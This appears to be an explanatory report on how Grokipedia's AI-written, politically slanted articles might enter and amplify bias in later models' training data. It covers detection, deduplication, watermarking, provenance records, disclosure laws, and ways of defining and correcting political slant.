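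Users also affect which outputs enter the next round. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which people whom a model serves badly use it less and so supply less of its later data. The loop increased what they call "preference bias" and decreased what they call "disparate bias".

**Model size** is hard to separate from the other differences between the studies. Political slant grew most in the smallest and oldest model, which fits the idea that better models copy more faithfully. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models revising their own work increasingly favoured it, and that larger models did so less. Accurate outside feedback also reduced this bias, which is relevant to Grokipedia because Grok reviews its own suggested edits. But Roe and colleagues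 saw amplification in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters as well as in smaller ones, so using a larger model doesn't always prevent it.

The type of bias may matter most, especially whether the model already had it. GPT-2 leaned right before its finetuning and then moved further right. The biography model had a gender gap of 10.3 points before training on the biographies. Kovač and colleagues' chains moved towards a lean that the base models seem to share. Roe and colleagues had to implant the traits they studied. A fresh copy of their original model has little tendency towards mystical language, so each restart would pull the model back towards using less of it. The iterated learning formula also predicts that this pull is weaker when each model learns from more text, and implanted traits did last longest under that condition.

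Hopelessness doesn't fit this explanation. It scored below 5 out of 100 in the original models, yet in chat experiments it was the trait most likely to grow again when Roe and colleagues reran a successful case with the same first model. Those models ended up repeating phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have collapsed into a loop that the judge scored as hopelessness.

### The missing experiment

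None of these researchers pretrained a large model on a slanted encyclopedia, had it write a new one and repeated the process. The experiments with political text used tweets and news articles, and all of the training was finetuning or brief continued pretraining. The biographies came to about 2 million tokens. If Grokipedia's 5.9 million pages matched the average length in Ahrefs's sample, it would hold roughly 30 billion tokens, about 15,000 times as many.

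In a smaller but still informative experiment, researchers could pretrain two models with about a billion parameters each on the same web text, adding Grokipedia articles to one corpus and Wikipedia articles on the same subjects to the other. Each model would write encyclopedia articles to train its successor, and both chains would receive the same fresh human text. Researchers would measure the difference in slant between the chains, because any slant from the shared web text would largely cancel out. If the difference shrank in every round, the choice of encyclopedia would have only a temporary effect, but if it grew while the articles stayed readable, the repeated training would be amplifying the slant.

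## Tracing and filtering machine-written reference text

A developer who wants to keep a slanted AI-written encyclopedia out of a training corpus must first find its text. This is easy on the encyclopedia's own website, but the text becomes harder to recognize each time someone copies, rewrites or summarizes it.

Ordinary filters are a poor safeguard, because even nonsense can pass them and a fluent encyclopedia article would pass far more easily. Some website owners use tools that trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless machine-made pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding one of these pages in FineWeb, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The page includes phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. In a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3% of the archived maze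 pages got through.

### Blocking a site and searching for copies

The simplest method is to exclude a list of domains. This produces almost no false positives, since every page on Grokipedia's domain belongs to Grokipedia. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), where it can, the company also applies websites' robots.txt rules for its own crawler to public datasets that others collected. Grokipedia's robots.txt file barred that crawler at launch. If the rule is still there, OpenAI should discard Grokipedia's pages even when they come from someone else's crawl.

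Filtering by domain misses copies on other sites. Only 12.2% of the matches to Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites. Grokipedia is much newer, and nobody seems to have measured how widely people have copied it.

Searching a corpus for Grokipedia's text would catch exact copies but miss paraphrases. Triedman and Mantzarlis released nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles, so a developer could break them into five-word sequences and search for those. The developer would first have to discard every sequence that also occurs in Wikipedia, or the search would flag ordinary copies of Wikipedia all over the web. *What did Elon change?* found passages that repeat Wikipedia word for word, including some in articles with no licence notice. The released articles also predate Grok's later rewrites, so the developer would need a newer copy of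 the site to search for the rewritten text.

### When a rewrite meets its original

Duplicate removal could delete a slanted rewrite of a Wikipedia article, delete the original instead, or keep both. FineWeb's developers used a common method called MinHash, which condenses each page into 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. The program treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. For two pages with a Jaccard similarity of J, the chance of this is:

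1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

Suppose a Wikipedia article contains 1,000 five-word sequences, and Grok changes 20 scattered words. Up to 100 sequences change, J falls to about 0.82, and the program has a 96% chance of detecting the pair. If Grok also adds 500 new sequences, J falls to 0.56 and the chance drops to 13%. Additions are common, as about 96% of Grokipedia's launch articles were at least as long as their Wikipedia counterparts, so both versions would often remain in the training data.

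When the program does detect the pair, it keeps one page and deletes the other. The choice often depends on something arbitrary, such as which page the program read first. If it keeps Grokipedia's page, it keeps all the changed sentences too. Wikipedia's version is more likely to be kept because so many sites copy it. If a group contains Wikipedia's article, nine copies of it and one Grokipedia version, a random choice would keep Grokipedia's version 9% of the time.

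Some programs delete repeated passages instead of whole pages. Google built its C4 dataset this way, keeping only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. If such a program processed a Wikipedia article before Grokipedia's rewrite of it, it would delete the shared passages from the rewrite and leave little except what Grok had changed. A rule against very short pages might then remove what was left, but a long article with many changes would stay in the dataset, and those changes would make up most of its remaining text.

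A developer could avoid most of this by ranking sources and keeping the copy from the most trusted one. That would preserve Wikipedia's wording over a light rewrite, but it wouldn't help with a heavy one.

### Keeping only older text

A cut-off date removes machine-written text without anyone having to recognize it. Language models wrote very little of the web before 2022, so a corpus limited to earlier crawls has almost no text from modern chatbots. It also excludes Grokipedia and every copy or paraphrase of it. The date has to come from the crawl archive, because website owners can put any date on a page.

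Training only on text from before 2022 would still leave plenty of material. Of the 71 Common Crawl archives that Visokay and colleagues studied, 30 date from before 2022, and together those 30 hold tens of billions of page copies, though many are repeats. But the model would have no information about DeWine's re-election in November 2022 or about a county official who first ran for office in 2024. A machine-written encyclopedia could influence a model most on obscure and recent subjects, and a cut-off would leave the model with no text about them.

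The largest developers still train on recent text. OpenAI gives December 2025 as the end of its crawling for GPT-5.5, and xAI gives June 2026 for Grok 4.5 and its update, so both periods include months when Grokipedia was online. Older text is still useful for testing detectors of machine-written text, since any page from 2019 that they flag is almost certainly a false alarm.

### Detectors and their errors

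A statistical detector estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues ran two such detectors on web pages. Binoculars uses the fact that machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable. It measures how predictable a text is to one language model and adjusts the result using a second model's predictions. The other, an open version of Pangram, was trained on examples labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-written.

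Even a good detector removes a lot of human writing when most of the corpus is human. Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human pages. It removes 90 machine-written pages and 45 human ones, so a third of the removed pages are human. Of the 865 pages left, 10 are machine-written, or about 1.2%. If a share α of the pages is synthetic, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

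- human share of removed pages = (1 − α)f ÷ [(1 − α)f + αd]
- synthetic share of remaining pages = α(1 − d) ÷ [α(1 − d) + (1 − α)(1 − f)]

The table compares that example with rates from Visokay and colleagues, using their estimates of AI text in August 2026.

| Pages and detector | Synthetic before | Caught | False alarms | Human share of removed pages | Synthetic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
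| Invented example | 10% | 90% | 5% | 33% | 1.2% |
| English-only pages, open Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Pages in English and another language, open Pangram | 20.2% | 72% | 28.5% | 61% | 9.0% |
| English-only pages, Pangram 4 | 32.8% | 87% | 0.01% | Under 0.1% | 6.0% |

Pangram 4, a newer commercial product, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. The 87% is an estimate based on its overlap with the open version on RAID, a collection of mostly 2023-era machine text, so its success with the newest models could differ. Visokay and colleagues tested it on a sample partly because it is priced by the word. The open version processed about 30 texts a second. At that speed, the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 crawl would take about 820 days, or less than a day with 1,000 copies running at once.

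Removing a page only when two detectors both flag it spares more human-written pages but misses more machine-written ones. On English pages from before 2022, open Pangram and Binoculars made their mistakes almost independently, and only 0.3% of the pages were flagged by both. A developer who used this rule would therefore lose few human-written pages, but would catch only about 58% of the machine-written texts in RAID, because each detector misses some that the other finds.

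Even imperfect filtering can greatly reduce slant. In the recursion where each model adds a lean of 0.1, cutting the synthetic share from 10% to 1.2% lowers the corpus's long-run shift from about 0.011 to 0.001. For the county official with 90% machine-written coverage, the detector in the invented example would cut the synthetic share to about 49% and the long-run shift from 0.9 to about 0.09. These figures assume that the detector's misses are random. If it consistently failed to recognize Grok's style, it could miss nearly all of Grokipedia while catching other models' text.

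### Whose writing the detectors remove

False alarms are more common on some kinds of pages than others. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. Many of the mistakes came from the same domains, which suggests that repeated page layouts triggered them. A filter could therefore remove most of a human-written site because of its menus and standard phrases.

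Filtering can also wrongly remove text by non-native English writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by people taking an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Simpler vocabulary makes writing more predictable, which those detectors treated as a sign of AI. Current detectors are much better, but the result is a reason to test each one on writing by the groups whose text it might remove.

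A detector based on predictability might also mistake famous text for machine writing, because models train on Wikipedia so often that they can predict parts of it almost perfectly. Trained detectors seem to avoid this mistake, at least in easy cases. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on a small curated set of human and AI texts that included Wikipedia pages. Error rates are much higher on real web pages, so a clean test set is a poor guide to performance on a crawl.

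Short passages are even harder to detect. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors on single social media posts. Their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written post above a random human one, was between 0.54 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. These detectors therefore probably can't reliably identify a single paragraph of a chatbot's answer pasted into a forum.

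A developer can instead score a large batch of documents at once, so that errors on individual documents partly cancel out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure the variety of a batch's vocabulary, how often it uses rare word sequences, and how much several small language models disagree about its predictability. Their score is the distance of these three measurements, f, from their average in text that predates chatbots, μ:

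score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Σ describes how the measurements vary, individually and together, in human text, so that an unusual value counts for more in a measurement that is normally stable. Myakala and colleagues found that a simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and corrected this by using separate human text to set the threshold. They paid particular attention to legal, clinical and programming text, because human writing of these kinds is repetitive in ways that resemble machine output. Their experiments were small. Once most of the synthetic text is gone, a developer who keeps deleting the highest-scoring batches may delete more human text than synthetic text.

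### Watermarks and the traces they leave

A watermark makes detection much more reliable, but only if the company that runs the writing model cooperates. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding few tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, G, among N tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, the number of standard deviations above chance is:

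z = (G − N/2) ÷ (√N/2)

A 200-token passage that is 60% green has a z-score of 2.8, which would occur by chance about once in 400 passages. A 6,500-word article with the same percentage has a z-score of about 18, which is practically impossible by chance. Encyclopedia articles are well suited to watermark detection because they are long, although names and dates leave the model little freedom to choose green tokens. A thorough paraphrase by another model would remove most of the watermark.

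Watermarks can also reveal what a later model trained on. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model finetuned on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the green tokens, which a tester with the key can detect in its predictions. Training on unmarked text was hard to detect in the most realistic scenarios. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a similar test in which one model wrote 5,000 worked answers under each of three watermarks, plus an unmarked set for comparison, and other models trained on them. Their mathematics scores improved by about the same amount with or without a watermark, so a company can mark its output without making it less useful.

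Finding a trace after finetuning does not guarantee finding one after pretraining. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the strength of the trace depends on the share of training text that carries the mark, the model's size and the training method. Suppose a model trained only on marked text would choose green tokens 60% of the time, 10 points above chance, and that this excess shrinks in proportion to the marked share. For that model, a tester would need about 400 predictions to reach a z of 4. If the marked encyclopedia were 0.3% of the corpus, the excess would be 0.03 points and the tester would need about 44 million predictions. Collecting that many is feasible, but tiny unrelated skews in the model's token choices could easily hide such a small excess. Questions about obscure people whose main biography is in the encyclopedia might give a clearer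 signal.

None of this can help with Grokipedia unless xAI watermarks Grok's articles and lets others test for the watermark. Even then, a trace would show that a model had trained on the articles, not that it had learned their slant.

### Signed records

A publisher can attach signed metadata to a file to record who or what made it, with which tool and when. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The publisher computes a short code from the content and signs it with a private key. Changing the content changes the code, so the signature no longer matches.

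A valid signature is strong evidence of who issued the record, though the publisher can still lie in it. The bigger weakness is that most text has no such record. Text that has one can easily lose it, because people copy the words without it and text extraction for training usually drops it. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the page.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia articles with a Wikipedia notice once had a public log of Grok's edits to Wikipedia's version. A developer could have used this log to find the changed sentences directly. But it was separate from the article text, and the articles without the notice, which differed more from Wikipedia, had no log.

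### From an answer back to its training documents

Another approach starts with a finished model and looks for the documents behind its answers. For models with public training data, exact search is the easiest method. The Allen Institute for AI's OlmoTrace tool finds long passages in its Olmo models' answers that also appear word for word in their training data. This can help trace memorized sentences, but not a political slant. A phrase such as "a longstanding pro-life advocate" could come from thousands of documents, and a match doesn't show that any of them caused the answer.

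Influence functions address the cause. They estimate how an answer would change if the model had trained slightly more on one document:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make a text more probable, and H describes how sharply the training loss rises when they move. If the directions for the document and the answer agree after adjusting for H, the document made the answer more likely. To study slant, a researcher could replace the answer with the difference between two phrasings, such as "pro-life" and "anti-abortion", and add up the influence of every Grokipedia article. The sum matters more than any single article's influence because slant probably comes from small contributions by many articles.

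In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues got a version of this method to work on an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. It was better than keyword search at finding the documents that affected the model's answers, but worse at finding documents that stated the fact in question. The documents that look like the source of a claim may therefore not be the ones that led the model to make it. The method also requires the model's parameters and training data, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

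### What audits and disclosures reveal

Outsiders can check the contents of a public corpus. They can check for pages using Hagar and Bandy's data on web addresses in released corpora. For datasets, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for finetuning. It found that popular hosting sites often left out the licence or listed the wrong one. Such an audit could find a dataset made from Grokipedia if its creators had named their source, but it could not find Grokipedia's text inside a company's private corpus.

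The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data for every general-purpose model they offer there. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. How much a summary would reveal about training on Grokipedia depends on how the developer obtained the text.

| How the text arrived | What the developer must disclose | Would it name Grokipedia? |
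|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | Probably |
| Common Crawl | The dataset's name | No |
| A copy on a site such as Hugging Face | The dataset's name, if it exceeds 3% of all the public text data used | Almost certainly not |
| The developer's own model wrote it for training | The model's name | No |
| Pasted passages on other websites | Those websites, if they are large enough | No |

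Grokipedia would easily be in the top 10% of domains, because most domains have only a handful of pages. As a separate dataset of about 30 billion tokens, it would pass the 3% threshold only if a developer used less than a trillion tokens of public text. The section on synthetic data covers only text that developers make or commission, so it leaves out machine-written pages that their crawlers happen to collect.

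Even the first row of the table depends on developers following the template. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries by March 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August. By then AIAL, an Irish research group, had found 39 summaries, but its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used, although anyone who knew the version could look up the pages in its index.

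AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries by early December and identified 46 models that seemed to lack one. It gave the highest marks mostly to small developers of open models. Grok 4.5's summary got a C for usefulness, and GPT-5.5's got a D+. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

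In their summaries, OpenAI and xAI both list filters for quality, duplicates, safety, illegal content and personal information, and both use a US government list of piracy sites to exclude some domains. Neither mentions removing AI-written pages or checking for political slant, but they might do so anyway, since the template's questions cover only copyright and illegal content. xAI names X as a source but not Grokipedia. It also lists Grok 4.3 as a model that wrote synthetic data but doesn't say what the model wrote, so readers can't tell whether that data included encyclopedia articles.

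California's law, AB 2013, is broader in some ways but less specific. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law requires only a high-level summary and doesn't require developers to name websites, so readers may learn only that a system was trained on "public internet data". California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but a description that broad would rarely give them enough information to trace a slant.

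xAI's lawsuit could narrow the law further. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, and an appeals court heard the company's challenge on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting greater transparency, on the grounds that a few large companies control what the public can know about these systems. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, also favour disclosure but argue that current policies often miss their aims because they pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. For a source like Grokipedia, an effective rule could be quite modest. A developer could keep its corpus private and still answer whether it contained pages from a particular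 domain, which the European Commission already recommends as a voluntary service for copyright holders.

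## Deciding what counts as slant and correcting for it

Filtering out machine-written text can remove neutral articles and leave slanted human-written ones. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four model judges rated 1,394 pairs of politicians' biographies. On average, they rated 851 of Grokipedia's and 980 of Wikipedia's as neutral. By those ratings, a developer who removed Grokipedia's versions and kept Wikipedia's would discard 851 neutral articles and keep 414 biased ones. The result depends heavily on the judge. By Claude's ratings, the developer would discard 212 neutral articles and keep 910 biased ones. By DeepSeek's, the developer would discard 1,173 neutral articles and keep 144 biased ones.

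To filter by slant instead, a developer must first decide what unslanted text looks like, and there is no agreed baseline for that.

### Possible baselines

One possible baseline for measuring slant is the views of voters. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* describes a study in which six language models chose between the policy programmes offered in real elections, without seeing the candidates' names. On balance, the models were to the left of the electorates. David Sacks shared the study and wrote that AI should be "politically unbiased and strive for the truth". Those aims can conflict if being unbiased means matching the voters, because a model would then have to be wrong about any fact that most voters had wrong. It would also have to change its views after every election.

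Another baseline is what opponents agree on. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, points to Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, which shows a note only when contributors with different perspectives agree on it. This works well for claims that both sides can check, but it provides no baseline for subjects on which they never agree, where slant matters most.

Most of the argument about Wikipedia is between two other baselines: equal treatment of left and right, and fidelity to published sources.

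### The case against Wikipedia

Musk calls Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". In September 2025, Sacks posted that "an army of left-wing activists" maintains Wikipedia's biographies and fights reasonable corrections, and that training AI on Wikipedia makes the problem worse. Musk announced Grokipedia in response to that post, according to The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Announces AI-Powered ‘Grokipedia’ To Challenge Left-Leaning Wikipedia*.

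Critics often point to how Wikipedia's editors rate news outlets. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, notes that they rate CNN, the New York Times and the BBC as generally reliable, and Fox News, Newsmax and the Federalist as generally unreliable. Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* objects to a Wikipedia article on the origin of Covid-19 that dismisses a laboratory leak as speculation without evidence. Silent Lunch argues that scientists are more divided than the article suggests, and that chatbots repeat its wording.

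The most systematic evidence comes from *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado collected 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organizations, and took a random sample of the Wikipedia paragraphs that mention them. GPT-3.5 rated each paragraph's use of the term as negative, neutral or positive. Right-leaning US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists got somewhat more negative ratings than left-leaning ones, as did right-leaning news organizations and Western prime ministers. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate, and found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or US think tanks.

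Older research found a slant in the same direction. In 2012 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that Wikipedia's articles on US politics used phrases favoured by Democrats in Congress, such as "estate tax", more than Republican ones such as "death tax". Rozado says Greenstein and Zhu's 2018 replication gave similar results, but Yasseri and Mohammadi say the 2012 study found a slant that weakened over time.

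Rozado also looked for the lean in AI. Using word embeddings made from Wikipedia's text, he measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words, then repeated the measurement with OpenAI's embeddings. The two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. OpenAI's models could hardly have influenced Wikipedia's text from 2022, but Rozado accepts that the models and Wikipedia could both reflect the same newspapers and books. He also notes that models show strong political preferences after post-training but not, as far as anyone can measure, before it. This makes it less likely that Wikipedia is the main cause, although Ceron and colleagues found the same lean in Olmo 3 before and after post-training.

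### Replies to the sentiment study

Bayer (2024), writing in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, takes the findings seriously but questions what they mean. Rozado checked his method on obvious cases such as "prosperity" and Joseph Goebbels, but he did not compare the ratings with those of human experts. In one published example, a paragraph said that a union had clashed with the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. GPT-3.5 marked the mention of the institute as negative because of the clash, even though the sentence contained no judgement of either side.

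The standard for measuring slant is also mostly American. Eight of the ten groups of people and organizations came from the United States, while Wikipedia's editors and readers come from all over the world. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, argued in 2006 that its community was probably slightly more liberal than the US population because English speakers elsewhere are. He called it preposterous to require the community to match American demographics.

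Equal sentiment may be the wrong target. Bayer compares unequal sentiment to Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, which is 97% male because the winners are. If one party's politicians had more criminal convictions, accurate biographies of them would be more negative. A critic can reply that the bias comes from how Wikipedia's editors decide which sources are reliable enough to establish such facts, a claim that counting positive and negative sentences can't confirm or rule out.

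The difference does not appear among British politicians. If left-leaning editors simply disliked conservatives, British Conservatives should fare worse too. Rozado suggests that greater polarization in the United States may explain the contrast. If so, the American result at least partly reflects how American politicians behave or how the press covers them.

### What open editing contributes

McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, explains that Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to summarize the best available sources in proportion, not to find a midpoint between left and right. The policy ranks sources by their record of checking facts and correcting errors. For example, an author who regrets that unicorns don't exist and one who is glad they don't can both be reliable, and either is preferable to one who says unicorns exist.

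McGrady thinks most complaints about Wikipedia are complaints about universities and the mainstream press. Anyone who thinks those institutions lean left will see the same lean in an encyclopedia that summarizes them. But editors keep a list of past verdicts on news outlets, and he agrees with critics that it has encouraged editors to classify whole outlets when they should be debating individual cases.

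Grokipedia seems to follow a different rule, giving more weight to what people say about themselves. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) compares the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of its author. His own website supplied 23 of the 98 citations on Grokipedia and three of the 29 on Wikipedia. Such a rule helps people whom the press ignores or treats unfairly, but it also lets politicians write much of their own record. That would fit the admiring tone that researchers have found in Grokipedia's political biographies.

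Yasseri agrees with Musk that Wikipedia is biased. Its editors are volunteers, and people who volunteer for the same project tend to share values and often politics. He defends it because readers can see its editors' arguments and join in, whereas a model's fluent prose hides any disagreement. DiResta and Robertson make a similar argument about Grokipedia's unreliable edit log. DiResta's own Grokipedia biography falsely said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She reported the error through the suggestion form, and the correction took about two weeks. On Wikipedia, she could have presented her evidence to other people and appealed if they rejected it.

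This argument has two weaknesses. First, the right to object is less useful if the people judging the objection mostly share one outlook, as Sacks alleges. Second, little of the visible disagreement gets into training data, so a model learns Wikipedia's wording with almost as little sign of dispute as Grokipedia's.

Open editing can still help later models indirectly. If someone corrects a slanted sentence, every developer who collects the page afterwards gets the corrected version. Nobody outside xAI could correct Grokipedia's articles during the five months when it processed no suggestions.

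### Excluding a source or lowering its weight

A developer who distrusts an encyclopedia can leave it out of the training data. White (2025), answering Sacks, pointed out that nobody forces AI companies to train on Wikipedia. Exclusion can work when it is thorough. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned little about the subject, and the gap persisted through a good deal of further training. But they could use the information when it appeared in their input. A chatbot that had never trained on Grokipedia could likewise repeat an article it retrieved.

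Dropping Wikipedia from the training data would probably change a model's politics less than Wikipedia's critics hope. In Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1, but Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the text. Even if all those pages leaned left, removing them would lower the ratio only to about 1.75. Removing Wikipedia would matter more in the later stages of training, where developers give it extra weight. It would also deprive the model of well-sourced descriptions of millions of subjects, many of which have little other coverage.

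Excluding a source from the training data favours the sources that remain, so it is fair to object that exclusion is a political choice. Without Grokipedia, Wikipedia's framing would have no large rival among English encyclopedias. If a developer also used Wikipedia editors' ratings to exclude news outlets, the filter would remove Fox News and keep CNN, regardless of the quality of individual articles.

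Giving a source a high weight is also a choice. When OpenAI made extra passes over Wikipedia to train GPT-3, it repeated Wikipedia's framing along with its facts. A developer can't avoid such choices by leaving the existing weights alone, because somebody chose those too.

Lowering an encyclopedia's weight in the training data is a milder step, and it may do little harm to the model's performance. In 2023 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues presented DoReMi, a method that sets each source's weight according to how much a small model still has to learn from it. DoReMi gave English Wikipedia less weight in the Pile, a public corpus, than the corpus's creators had. A larger model trained with the new weights predicted text better in every part of the corpus than one trained with the original weights, even in the parts given less weight. DoReMi optimizes prediction and doesn't consider politics,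 but the result suggests that Wikipedia's traditional weight is not essential.

A lower weight does less for obscure people. When a model reads a page only once, lowering the weight of pages like it means discarding some of them at random. The invented county official's Grokipedia biography supplied 39% of the text about her. To bring Grokipedia's average share for people like her down to about 10%, a developer would have to keep roughly one such biography in four. The officials whose biographies stayed in the corpus would still have 39% of their text from Grokipedia, and the others would have none.

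### Balancing one lean with another

Instead of removing text, a developer can add text that leans the other way. If a source has weight w and leans e to one side of the baseline, text that leans c to the other side cancels it when its weight is:

v = w × e ÷ c

A developer can offset a slant with a small amount of strongly partisan text from the other side, but the model then learns from that partisan text. Mildly partisan text is safer, but the developer needs more of it.

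To match the number of left-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main corpus, its developers would have to add right-leaning text equal to about 1.7% of the corpus, or roughly 100 billion tokens if the documents are of average length. All of Grokipedia, at around 30 billion tokens, would supply less than a third of that even if every article leaned right, and most of its articles aren't political.

A balanced corpus doesn't guarantee balanced answers. A model trained on text that uses "pro-life" and "anti-abortion" equally often could still favor one side in any single answer. It may also keep an earlier slant, as GPT-2 did when Wang and colleagues finetuned it on balanced news articles.

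According to DiResta, Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder and now one of its main critics, has proposed that Wikipedia allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, such as a "pro-life" and a "pro-choice" article on the same abortion topic. Developers could then balance their training data more easily by using both in equal amounts. This suits disputes about values, but on a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, equal space would make a discredited claim look far better supported than it is. Balancing also favours whichever groups the developer recognizes as the two sides, usually the largest parties, over everyone else.

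### Labelling documents with their source

A developer can keep both encyclopedias in the training data and put a label, such as the website's address, before each document. The model then learns separate patterns for each label. If Grokipedia uses "pro-life" 80% of the time and other pages use it 30% of the time, a model trained with labels can learn both rates. Without labels, it has to infer the source from the style or blend the two rates.

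Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put web addresses before the documents for most of pretraining and left them out at the end, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary training with a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic, so the model had connected the address with a way of writing. They didn't measure political slant, but a label might affect framing in the same way. Kovač and colleagues found that the effects of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text mostly stayed separate, which is also encouraging.

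Labels are accurate only if the record of where text came from is accurate. A paragraph that a user copied from Grokipedia into a blog would be labelled with the blog's address. Labels also don't settle which source a model should believe. When a user asks an ordinary question, the developer must choose a label for the answer or let the model fall back on its own mixture of sources. The developer therefore still faces the choice of baseline, but in the finished product instead of the training data. Wikipedia's label would favour Wikipedia's framing, and Grokipedia's would favour xAI's. One clear advantage of the method is that a developer can change the label later without retraining the model.

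### Adjusting the model in post-training

Post-training on even-handed answers is the correction that requires the fewest resources. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The same technique can also introduce slant in any direction. Rozado showed in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) that finetuning on modest amounts of partisan text was enough to move a model towards a chosen position on the political spectrum.

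McGrady argues that Grokipedia's training data hardly matters, because Musk can override its influence with later adjustments. That probably goes too far. The owner of a model can adjust its answers only on subjects that he or his staff think to check, which leaves out many obscure ones, such as county officials.

Some conservatives draw the opposite conclusion and blame post-training for the whole problem. According to a commentary in TheBlaze, this is only partially correct, because post-training can push a model to the left, but removing it would not leave an objective model. The measurements of pretraining corpora support that view. Whoever writes the examples and ranks the answers has the most to gain from post-training, and outsiders can't inspect that work at most companies.

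### The US order on ideological neutrality

The US government has adopted its own baseline for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires these models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It doesn't regulate the models that companies sell to the public.

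Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models.

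Agencies were still putting the order into effect in autumn 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, made a new AI contract clause mandatory on 19 October, while work on a permanent rule continued. The law firm Baker Botts had complained that a March draft banned "ideological content" without giving a standard for it. Contractors objected that they could not guarantee the neutrality of other companies' models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

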